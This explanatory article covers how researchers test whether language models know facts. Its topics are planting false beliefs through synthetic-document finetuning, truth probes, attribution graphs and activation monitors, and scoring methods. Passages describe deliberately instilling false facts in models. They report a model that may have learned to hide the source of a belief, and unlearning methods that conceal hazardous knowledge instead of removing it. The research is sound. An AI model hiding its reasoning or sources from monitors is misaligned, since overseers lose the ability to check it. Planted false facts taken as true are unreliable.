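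- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions stating the false fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The model's weights stay the same.
- **Direct editing.** A program called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that a particular subject leads to a new object, here "450°F" instead of "350°F".
- **Synthetic documents.** Another model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the false fact as true, and the model trains on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

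The researchers measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the planted fact in tasks that don't ask about it directly. They asked the model for smart oven code (a practical task), safety rules for commercial bakeries (a causal implication), and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

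Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these questions, except for some of the least plausible facts. Direct editing mostly failed. It often planted one aspect of a fact without the rest, partly because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single sentences before AlphaEdit could use it. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using direct editing to change a simple fact, such as a capital city.

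The variety of the documents mattered here too. With the total fixed at 40,000, models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on many kinds of document, but did much worse on questions about consequences. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, varied restatements nearly closed the gap. The results may differ because a bakery's maintenance budget is much further from the planted fact than the melting of a metal vessel is.

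The second part of belief depth is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact. The models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to convince Claude that it was wrong.

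Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. A model switched between the false and true versions while reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that models may not have been trained to question their beliefs, so this isn't strong evidence that the planted facts would withstand a determined effort to check them.

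Later users of the method report less consistent results. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that recalled a planted fact when asked directly but ignored it in practical tasks. Results improved when the training documents resembled the tasks, or even began with the test prompts. This helps make a model act on a fact, but it defeats the purpose of a consequence question, which is to test the model on something unlike its training data.

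### Probing for belief

The third part of belief depth is whether the model represents a planted falsehood internally in the same way as a true statement. The researchers tested this with truth probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They trained a standard probe on general knowledge they hadn't altered and applied it to the planted facts. It usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, in both the prompted models and those trained on documents.

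This test is too easy, because the prompted models also passed it, although many of them abandoned the false fact as soon as someone argued with them. For a stricter version, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false events from before that date.

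A probe can distinguish a planted fact from other facts even if the model believes it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity reflects how recently it learned something. After a model was trained in six stages, its average activity for each stage's data lay along a straight line in the order of training. A probe could therefore detect that a fact is new without detecting that it is false. Slocum and colleagues also planted true facts to reduce this risk, but they suspect that their probe responded to words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

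### Why some facts stayed brittle

The belief that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, was among the least stable, and whether a model seemed to hold it depended on the question. A model trained on documents about the false law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when it had to criticise a text stating it.

The likely reason is that such a fact contradicts a great deal of other knowledge, all of which stays in the model. Nothing else in physics has to change if a golfer turned down a contract, whereas an inverse-cube law conflicts with everything the model has learned about orbits. A request to check the claim gives the model many reasons to reject it. Several results fit this explanation:

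- The more probable the original model had found a false claim, the better the planting worked. This accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.
- Warnings in the training documents that their contents were false weakened belief only in the most implausible facts.
- Implausible facts needed more varied material. For one of them, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

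A tester who wants to study how a model uses a planted fact should choose a plausible one that contradicts little else the model has learned, because such facts are easier to plant. If the tester plants a false law of gravity and the model then fails a question about gravity, the tester can't easily tell whether the model failed to learn the new law or answered from the old one. An implausible fact is a better choice for studying conflict between memories.

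### Belief or role-play

A model may also act on a planted fact because it is playing along. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with the false claim that honey spoils quickly. When told to pretend the claim was true, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on four measures of belief from earlier research. It did about as well when the prompt also included challenges from that research.

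Slocum and colleagues tried the same instruction and got a different result. Their pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the challenges and the facts were different, but they show that a model can pass or fail a scrutiny test depending on the exact wording. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which its instructions were to pretend that a false fact was true. The trained model no longer acted on the fact without those instructions, so learning to pretend evidently didn't have the same effect as learning from documents.

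Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, made the distinction harder to draw. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They put a new false fact in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

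The model was less convincing when challenged. In one test, after the user objected twice, it kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model. Models trained separately on each fact kept to the false facts more often. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%, so it mostly followed the tag openly.

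Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. They appeared often when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but hardly ever in the trained model. However, the training also made them much rarer for false statements outside the tag, so the tool may partly have detected a general weakening of the model's response to falsehoods. Its output also didn't predict which facts this model would defend. After a further round of training that penalised any mention of the tag, the belief rate rose, but the researchers warn that the model may only have learned not to mention its source.

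A model can learn a general habit of going along with what it is told, and in a trivia test this habit can look like knowledge of a particular fact. The tester should therefore keep the planted fact out of the prompt, ask for its consequences and include at least one challenge.

Planting a fact can also interfere with other controls. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%, while models trained on documents about a single false fact gave it 34%. A tester who uses invented names to measure the guess rate therefore needs to measure it separately for the model with the planted fact.

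### How far planted facts resemble ordinary ones

The experiments cover few facts compared with what a model learns in its original training. O'Neill and colleagues' longest sequence had 20 facts, and Slocum and colleagues planted 24 in their main tests. The models also learned these facts in a short burst of training after everything else, whereas an ordinary fact about Paris appears in many contexts over a much longer period, mixed with millions of others.

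This could make planted facts either easier or harder to use. A model may bring them up too readily because they are recent and the training on them was concentrated. Slocum and colleagues found that the first version of their method made models mention the planted subject when answering distantly related questions, and they added the web pages and a marker at the start of each document partly to prevent this. But Balesni and colleagues' models could combine a planted fact with an ordinary one and not with another planted fact, which suggests that models may store planted and ordinary facts differently.

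Researchers can come closer to ordinary learning by inserting invented passages during the original training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports an experiment that tested three levels of learning: the exact sentence, a paraphrase, and a conclusion that combines several sentences of the passage. The probability of each answer rose in steps as training continued. Most testers can't run such an experiment because they lack access to the original training process.

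Success with a planted fact is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to use a fact beyond the wordings it has seen. Failure is weaker evidence about how the model handles facts it already had, because the method of planting could be responsible. A tester can check for this by asking the same types of question about ordinary facts. If a model reliably works out the consequences of an obscure real person's birthplace but not those of a planted one, the planting caused the failure.

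## Looking inside the model for the route to the answer

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. Both routes give the same answer, and may still do so however the tester rewords the question. The model's internal activity can sometimes show which route it took.

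As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Probes, which researchers also used on planted facts, can learn to predict from these numbers whether, for example, a question has a false premise. Most probes multiply each number h by a weight w, add up the results and a constant b, and convert the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

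Researchers fit the probe's weights and constant to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may not use it when it answers.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change part of its internal activity and check whether the answer changes, as in the causal tracing of GPT-2 XL. This intervention can push the model into a state that never occurs naturally, so the result may not apply to its ordinary answers.

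### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the answer about Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's individual units, called neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for them, with 30 million "features". Many features become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and the researchers labelled them by reading texts in which they were active. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps towards one answer.

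In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. Together they made "Austin" the most likely answer. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. This result doesn't distinguish between the routes, because both start from Dallas.

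Changing the middle step from Texas to California tests whether the model uses that step to reach its answer. The researchers ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that represent California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct link between Dallas and Austin, it should still have answered "Austin".

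The swap shows that the middle step can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed to the original answer. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is more drastic than switching it off. Some replacements that weren't US states also had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed.

A two-step route could consist of two entity associations, Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. The request for a capital also mattered, because Claude stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed the features for naming one. But these interventions don't show whether the word "containing" affected Claude's answer. A tester could check this by asking for the capital of the state directly north of the one containing Dallas. The correct answer is Oklahoma City, but a model that only follows associations from "Dallas"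 and "capital" would probably still answer "Austin".

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The same study examined how Claude decides whether to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names activate these features further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

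A familiar name can suppress the "can't answer" features even if Claude doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Karpathy's name weakly activated several "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This may help explain why wrong answers based on associations were more common for popular subjects in an earlier study of Llama-3-8B.

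The finding also weakens a control that uses invented names. If a model declines to say where "Elsa Lindvarn" was born but answers for Astrid Lindgren, it may just be recognising Lindgren's name. A better comparison is a question about Lindgren that the model is very unlikely to be able to answer, such as the name of her dentist in 1950. If the model confidently answers that too, its willingness to answer is weak evidence of what it has stored.

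This explanation of the circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

The model also reached the answer "Basketball" by more than one route. One started from Jordan's name, and another from the word "sport", which made sports in general more likely. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar combination in a much smaller model. Attribution graphs could, in principle, also test whether a model associates a sentence template with a subject domain. A tester would check whether "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" activates features for naming a country, and whether those features stay inactive when the same words are in a different order.

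Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often the method worked, so it doesn't show how often Claude works in steps. The published cases are the successes, and even in these the method explains only a small part of what the model was doing. Routes with clear intermediate concepts may be easier to recognise in a graph than a mass of weak associations, so the successful cases could make the model's reasoning look tidier than it usually is.

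### Are a fact and its reverse stored together?

A model that answers correctly in both directions could have stored a single fact or a separate one for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which of these happens in models trained to overcome the reversal curse.

In ordinary training, a model that reads "A > B" learns to predict B after A, but never has to predict A from B. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In the fill-in-the-blank method, used to train BERT, the model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In the other, the model reads a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then predicts the complete sentence one token at a time. Most facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relation is reversible. The test facts appeared only forwards, and the researchers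 asked about them in reverse.

| Test facts | Fill in the blanks | Incomplete copy first | Either method, if the model never has to predict A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-part facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary training scored close to zero. The two alternatives in the last two rows are hard to compare because the researchers used BERT for one and the much larger Gemma 3 for the other.

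The models in the last column scored zero on reverse questions because they never had to produce A in training, though they saw A in every training sentence and had to predict other parts of the sentence. In a related experiment, fill-in-the-blank models that never had to predict B couldn't even complete the forward sentence. Models apparently can't give a name as an answer if it served only as context in training.

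The researchers then compared the models' internal activity just before the answer in each direction. They measured how far apart two lists of numbers, u and v, point:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. On average across 20 facts, a fact and its reverse remained far apart under both methods.

Two distant points could still have a consistent relationship, so that the same change always turns a fact into its reverse. To look for one, the researchers subtracted the activity for the reverse fact from the activity for the forward fact, then trained a probe to tell these differences from those between two separate facts. In models that had seen an incomplete copy first, the probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. In the fill-in-the-blank models, it mainly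 failed to distinguish them from two facts about the same subject.

These results suggest that the models stored each direction as a separate entry, as a company might keep one phone list sorted by name and another sorted by number. Employees could look up anyone in either direction, but a number corrected in only one list would still be wrong in the other. A tester could check for this by training a model on a correction in one direction only, then asking the reverse question. If the model still gives the old answer, the two directions are at least partly independent.

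Separate entries can encode more than an association between two entities. One training sentence stated that "femp are more dangerous than glon". If the models had merely linked the two names, they should have completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", but they never did so in this kind of test. They used the relation correctly in both directions, which is much of what an internal model of a fact requires, even if they had no single representation of it.

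The internal evidence for separate storage is also less direct than the scores. Just before answering, the model is about to produce B in one direction and A in the other, so its activity should differ even if both answers come from a shared store. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that a fact and its reverse should still be more closely connected than unrelated facts. The two measurements also seem to conflict on which training method groups facts more strongly by subject, so the details of storage remain uncertain.

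The probe could also have missed a nonlinear link, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose two numbers in the activity have the same sign for every fact paired with its reverse and opposite signs for every other pair. Multiplying them would identify all the reversals. But if each number is positive half the time in both groups, neither is informative alone. A probe that only adds weighted numbers would then be right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

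### Internal signs of a false premise

GPT-4 and other models often answer a faulty question even though they can identify the fault when asked. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether internal activity is a better guide than a model's own judgement, using five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Wagner selected 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without from CREPE, a collection of questions that people posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

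He used a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question with a false premise gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen question without one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. AUROC differs from the share of questions classified correctly. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.74 means the best cut-off gets only about 68% of the questions right.

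| Source of the score | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| A classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
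| Difference in average activity on CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

The method in the last row takes the average activity for questions with false premises, subtracts the average for sound ones, and scores each new question by how far its activity lies in the direction of that difference. Both internal methods detected false premises better than asking the models did. The models' confidence was almost useless, since they answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

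However, the internal methods had an advantage, because Wagner fitted them to labelled examples from CREPE, whereas the models judged the premises without such training. A fairer comparison uses probes he trained on a different question set, SelfAware. These scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, while the best way of asking each model scored 0.59–0.67. For four of the five models, the two scores differed by at most 0.03, which could easily be chance with about 500 test questions. The models' internal activity does seem to contain information about false premises, but much of the probes' lead may come from training on similar questions.

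On SelfAware, which contains answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes scored 0.97–0.99. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions scored 0.87. The two kinds of question came from different sources and differed in subject and vocabulary, so Wagner warns against treating the probes' scores as evidence of a clean internal representation. Some of the signal does go beyond wording. In one model, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on questions about real and invented countries, although the unanswerable questions in the two sets shared no vocabulary.

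Even a good probe for answerability doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe's average score was nearly the same for questions the model answered correctly (0.90) and answerable questions it got wrong (0.86), compared with −0.90 for unanswerable questions.

Separate probes that predicted whether an answer would be correct scored 0.59–0.64 in the two smallest models and 0.80–0.88 in the other three. But a guess can also be correct, so these probes don't rule out guessing.

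The false-premise signal still has a practical use. When Wagner told a model to check premises, the model challenged both true and false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only for questions that a probe had flagged tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### The tools in December 2026

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team no longer gives priority to fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

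Anthropic made the change partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. So a tester who gets a one-word answer from such a model can't assume that the model took no intermediate steps.

Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models in production, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version in which one language model describes the activity in words and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description. The two train together to make the reconstruction more accurate. The descriptions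 became more informative during training, but the training doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful. A description that mentions Texas is therefore a reason to test whether the model used Texas as a step, but it doesn't prove that the model did.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as a preliminary result that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. The lens applies a single linear transformation at each layer, so it could miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

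Some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons can detect harmful text without any labelled examples, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. As with WikiProfile, a model's failure to answer doesn't show that the fact is missing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic than Anthropic's team and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of weights.

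These tools are practical mainly with open models, because outsiders usually can't inspect the activity of a closed one. A tester could ask an open model which currency a visitor to Paris needs, use a lens to look for "France" in the middle layers, and then replace it with "Japan". If the model used the country to work out the currency, the answer should change from the euro to the yen. The tester should also make equally strong changes to unrelated concepts. Suppose that, in 50 such questions, swapping the country produces the new country's currency 40 times, while unrelated changes produce it twice. Then the model can very probably get from the country to the currency, and the lens has found a step that affects the answer. If the unrelated changes also usually alter the answer, the interventions are probably just disrupting the model.

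## Scoring the results and working one test through

Testers of closed models can usually judge only by the answers. A test of 100 facts produces thousands of answers, and whether a model seems to know a fact can depend on how the tester counts them.

### Right once or right every time

Suppose a tester asks for Astrid Lindgren's birthplace in four wordings, six times each, and the model answers correctly 6, 6, 5 and 6 times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, define several ways to score such a family of prompts. For a single prompt with c correct answers in n runs, they use three measures:

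- single-try accuracy = c / n
- success on at least one of k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- success on all k tries = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The last formula therefore gives the share of possible selections that contain only correct answers. For a whole family, the researchers multiply these shares:

success on every try and variant = product of C(c, k) / C(n, k) over all prompts in the family

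They use six runs and selections of four, which gives these scores for the example:

| Wording | Correct runs | Single-try accuracy | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.833 | 1 | 5/15 = 0.333 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole family | 23 of 24 | 0.958 | 1 | 0.333 |

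One wrong answer in 24 lowers the strict score to 1/3, because 10 of the 15 possible selections for paraphrase 2 include it. The score is also coarse, since a prompt with four correct runs gets 0.067 and one with three or fewer gets 0, so it is best to average it over many facts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 families of four prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and each solved every family at least once. But they averaged only 85.8% when all runs and variants had to be right.

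The strict score falls less when a model's errors are concentrated in a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had been spread evenly over all runs, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. Its strict score was 92.4%, because it mostly failed the same few prompts every time. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model never got right and half from prompts it sometimes got right. A trivia tester should separate these cases too, because if a model always fails one wording, that wording is probably the problem, whereas occasional errors suggest unstable recall.

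Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the other prompts in the same family. But different models often failed the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the researchers had checked it by hand. When most models fail the same variant in a trivia test, the tester should reread the prompt before concluding anything about the models.

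Only the scoring method applies to trivia. The exam consists of elementary tasks, such as counting objects, and 79 of the 136 families use images. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the 85.8% doesn't show how reliably models answer questions about birthplaces.

A high strict score doesn't prove knowledge, since a model can also guess consistently. The tester should use the strict score only for wordings that ought to have the same answer, and score the nonsense prompts and other controls separately. A looser rule, such as WikiProfile's majority threshold for each question, would pass the family in the table.

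### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 73 after the tester rewords them. Twelve answers become wrong and five become right. The other 83 questions are scored the same both times, so they give no information about whether the new wording is harder.

If rewording made no difference overall, each of the 17 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction:

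p = 2 × [C(17, 12) + C(17, 13) + … + C(17, 17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

This is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1. With 17 changed answers, a difference of at least seven points in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. If eight answers had become wrong and one had become right, the drop would also be seven points but the p-value would be 0.04, so the p-value can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

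A p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that rewording is harmless, because the test may be too small. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.001. Some answers would change even with the same wording, so it helps to ask the original version twice and count the changes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question for a similar reason. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and pairing removes much of this variation. In his example, where the models' scores correlate at 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

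Six answers about Lindgren provide less information than one answer about each of six writers, because answers about the same person are related. In Miller's example of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the margin of error tripled once he accounted for this kind of relationship. A trivia tester can avoid understating the margin of error by combining all runs of a prompt into one score per fact before comparing facts. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds, so reducing it further requires testing more facts.

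Testing many kinds of prompt also makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After using Holm's method to correct for all 36 possible comparisons, it found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and no corrected value may be lower than the one before it. The paper had only the overall scores, so it couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

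### Mistakes in reading the answers

Before scoring an answer, software has to find it in the model's reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one saved set of replies to mathematics problems with three rules for finding the final answer. The model's accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a larger difference on a cybersecurity test, where one model scored 0.3% when its answers had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

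Automatic matching underrates some models more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared automatic matching with a language model's judgement of the same replies. Human raters agreed with the judge model 97.5% of the time. On questions about a given passage, Gemma 3 4B almost always followed the format, but automatic matching still lowered its measured accuracy by 30.8 points, largely because its answers were too wordy. On multiple-choice questions, automatic matching moved Qwen3-32B down about 18 places in the ranking.

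A limit on reply length can distort scores even more. Verma found that Qwen3-8B solved 0.08% of the mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. A trivia tester who expects one-word answers might set a low limit, but a model that reasons first could reach it before answering. The tester should therefore record how many replies reached the limit.

These scoring errors can affect one kind of prompt more than another. Suppose a model responds to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "I don't understand what you're asking about Paris, the capital of France." A program that searches for "France" would count this objection as the expected answer. The model would seem to rely on the template or the name even though it had correctly rejected the nonsense.

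### Using another model as the judge

A language model can recognise such an objection, but it makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these mistakes distort a score:

reported accuracy = true accuracy × share of right answers passed + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed

In one of their examples, the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above that. If a model gives the expected answer to 90% of ordinary questions and 10% of nonsense prompts, the measured rates are 84% and 36%. The difference shrinks from 80 points to 48, and the model seems to give the expected answer to nonsense prompts far more often than it does.

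If people grade a sample of the same replies, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the score:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

For the nonsense prompts, this gives (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the sample and in the test. Replies to nonsense may be harder to grade than replies to ordinary questions, so people should check a sample of replies to each kind of prompt.

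A judge model can agree with human raters on most answers and still make errors that mostly go one way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, but the judge passed 62.1% of the answers while the raters passed 72.0%.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps, because judges without one tend to accept wrong answers, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). But a judge with an incomplete reference may reject a correct answer. Lindgren was born at Näs, a farm just outside Vimmerby, so a judge whose reference lists only "Vimmerby" could reject the more precise answer, "Näs".

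*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Calderon and colleagues found that graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of the WikiProfile responses they compared, so the choice between these two hardly mattered, though both could still have made the same errors. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review answers that their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. This review could not reveal wrong answers that the judge had passed.

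### Keeping the test items private

A model may do well on a published test because it saw the prompts in training. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. They released complete families, so no public prompt is a close variant of a private one.

Trivia facts are public, but testers can keep their paraphrases, invented names and nonsense prompts private. Lacker's questions and the nonsense prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may now be in a recent model's training data. If a model rejects that prompt but answers new nonsense prompts, the rejection is poor evidence that it recognizes nonsense. Testing a commercial model also sends the prompts to the company that runs it, so it is safer to write new ones for each major test.

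### A complete test of a hypothetical model

The model and all results in this example are invented. The tester chooses 100 writers who were born in small towns and died elsewhere, and checks that the model correctly names the county or region each town is in. The tester asks every question six times, each time in a new conversation without web search or written reasoning. A fact counts towards a total if at least four of the six replies fit the description in the third column. A judge model grades the replies, and people check a sample for each kind of prompt.

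| Prompt | Example | Reply counted | Facts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" | Vimmerby | 84 |
| Invented name | "Where was Elsa Lindvarn born?" | Vimmerby | 3 |
| Original and three paraphrases | "What is Astrid Lindgren's birthplace?" | Vimmerby for all four | 74 |
| Reversed | "Which children's author was born in Vimmerby in 1907?" | Astrid Lindgren | 66 |
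| Disfluent | "Sideways were Astrid Lindgren poured?" | Vimmerby | 9 |
| Disfluent, shuffled | "Poured Astrid Lindgren were sideways?" | Vimmerby | 8 |
| Disfluent, swapped name | "Sideways were Vitamin D poured?" | Any town | 4 |
| Absurd | "In which colour was Astrid Lindgren born?" | A rejection | 93 |
| Sensible, same structure | "In which month was Astrid Lindgren born?" | A rejection | 5 |
| Consequence | "Which county is Astrid Lindgren's birthplace in?" | Kalmar County | 69 |
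| Consequence, invented name | "Which county is Elsa Lindvarn's birthplace in?" | Kalmar County | 11 |
| Different question | "Where did Astrid Lindgren die?" | Vimmerby, which is wrong | 6 |

Guessing from a cue explains very little of the 84% result. With a guess rate of 3%, the estimated share of stored facts is (0.84 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), which is still about 84%.

Memorised wording can't explain the 74 facts the model got right in all four wordings. For the first paraphrase, seven answers became wrong and four became right, which gives a p-value of 0.55. The average strict score for the four wordings is 0.66. It could not have exceeded 0.74, because a family scores 0 if any of its wordings has three or fewer correct runs. The difference of 0.08 comes from occasional errors on facts the model usually gets right.

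The paraphrases also count against a template-domain association, since they use different templates. The nonsense prompts are further evidence against it, because keeping the original word order adds only one correct answer and swapping the name rarely produces a town. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, since the model rejected most of the nonsense prompts, and the absurd questions show that it is generally good at rejecting questions that make no sense. It might have a template-domain association that these rejections hide.

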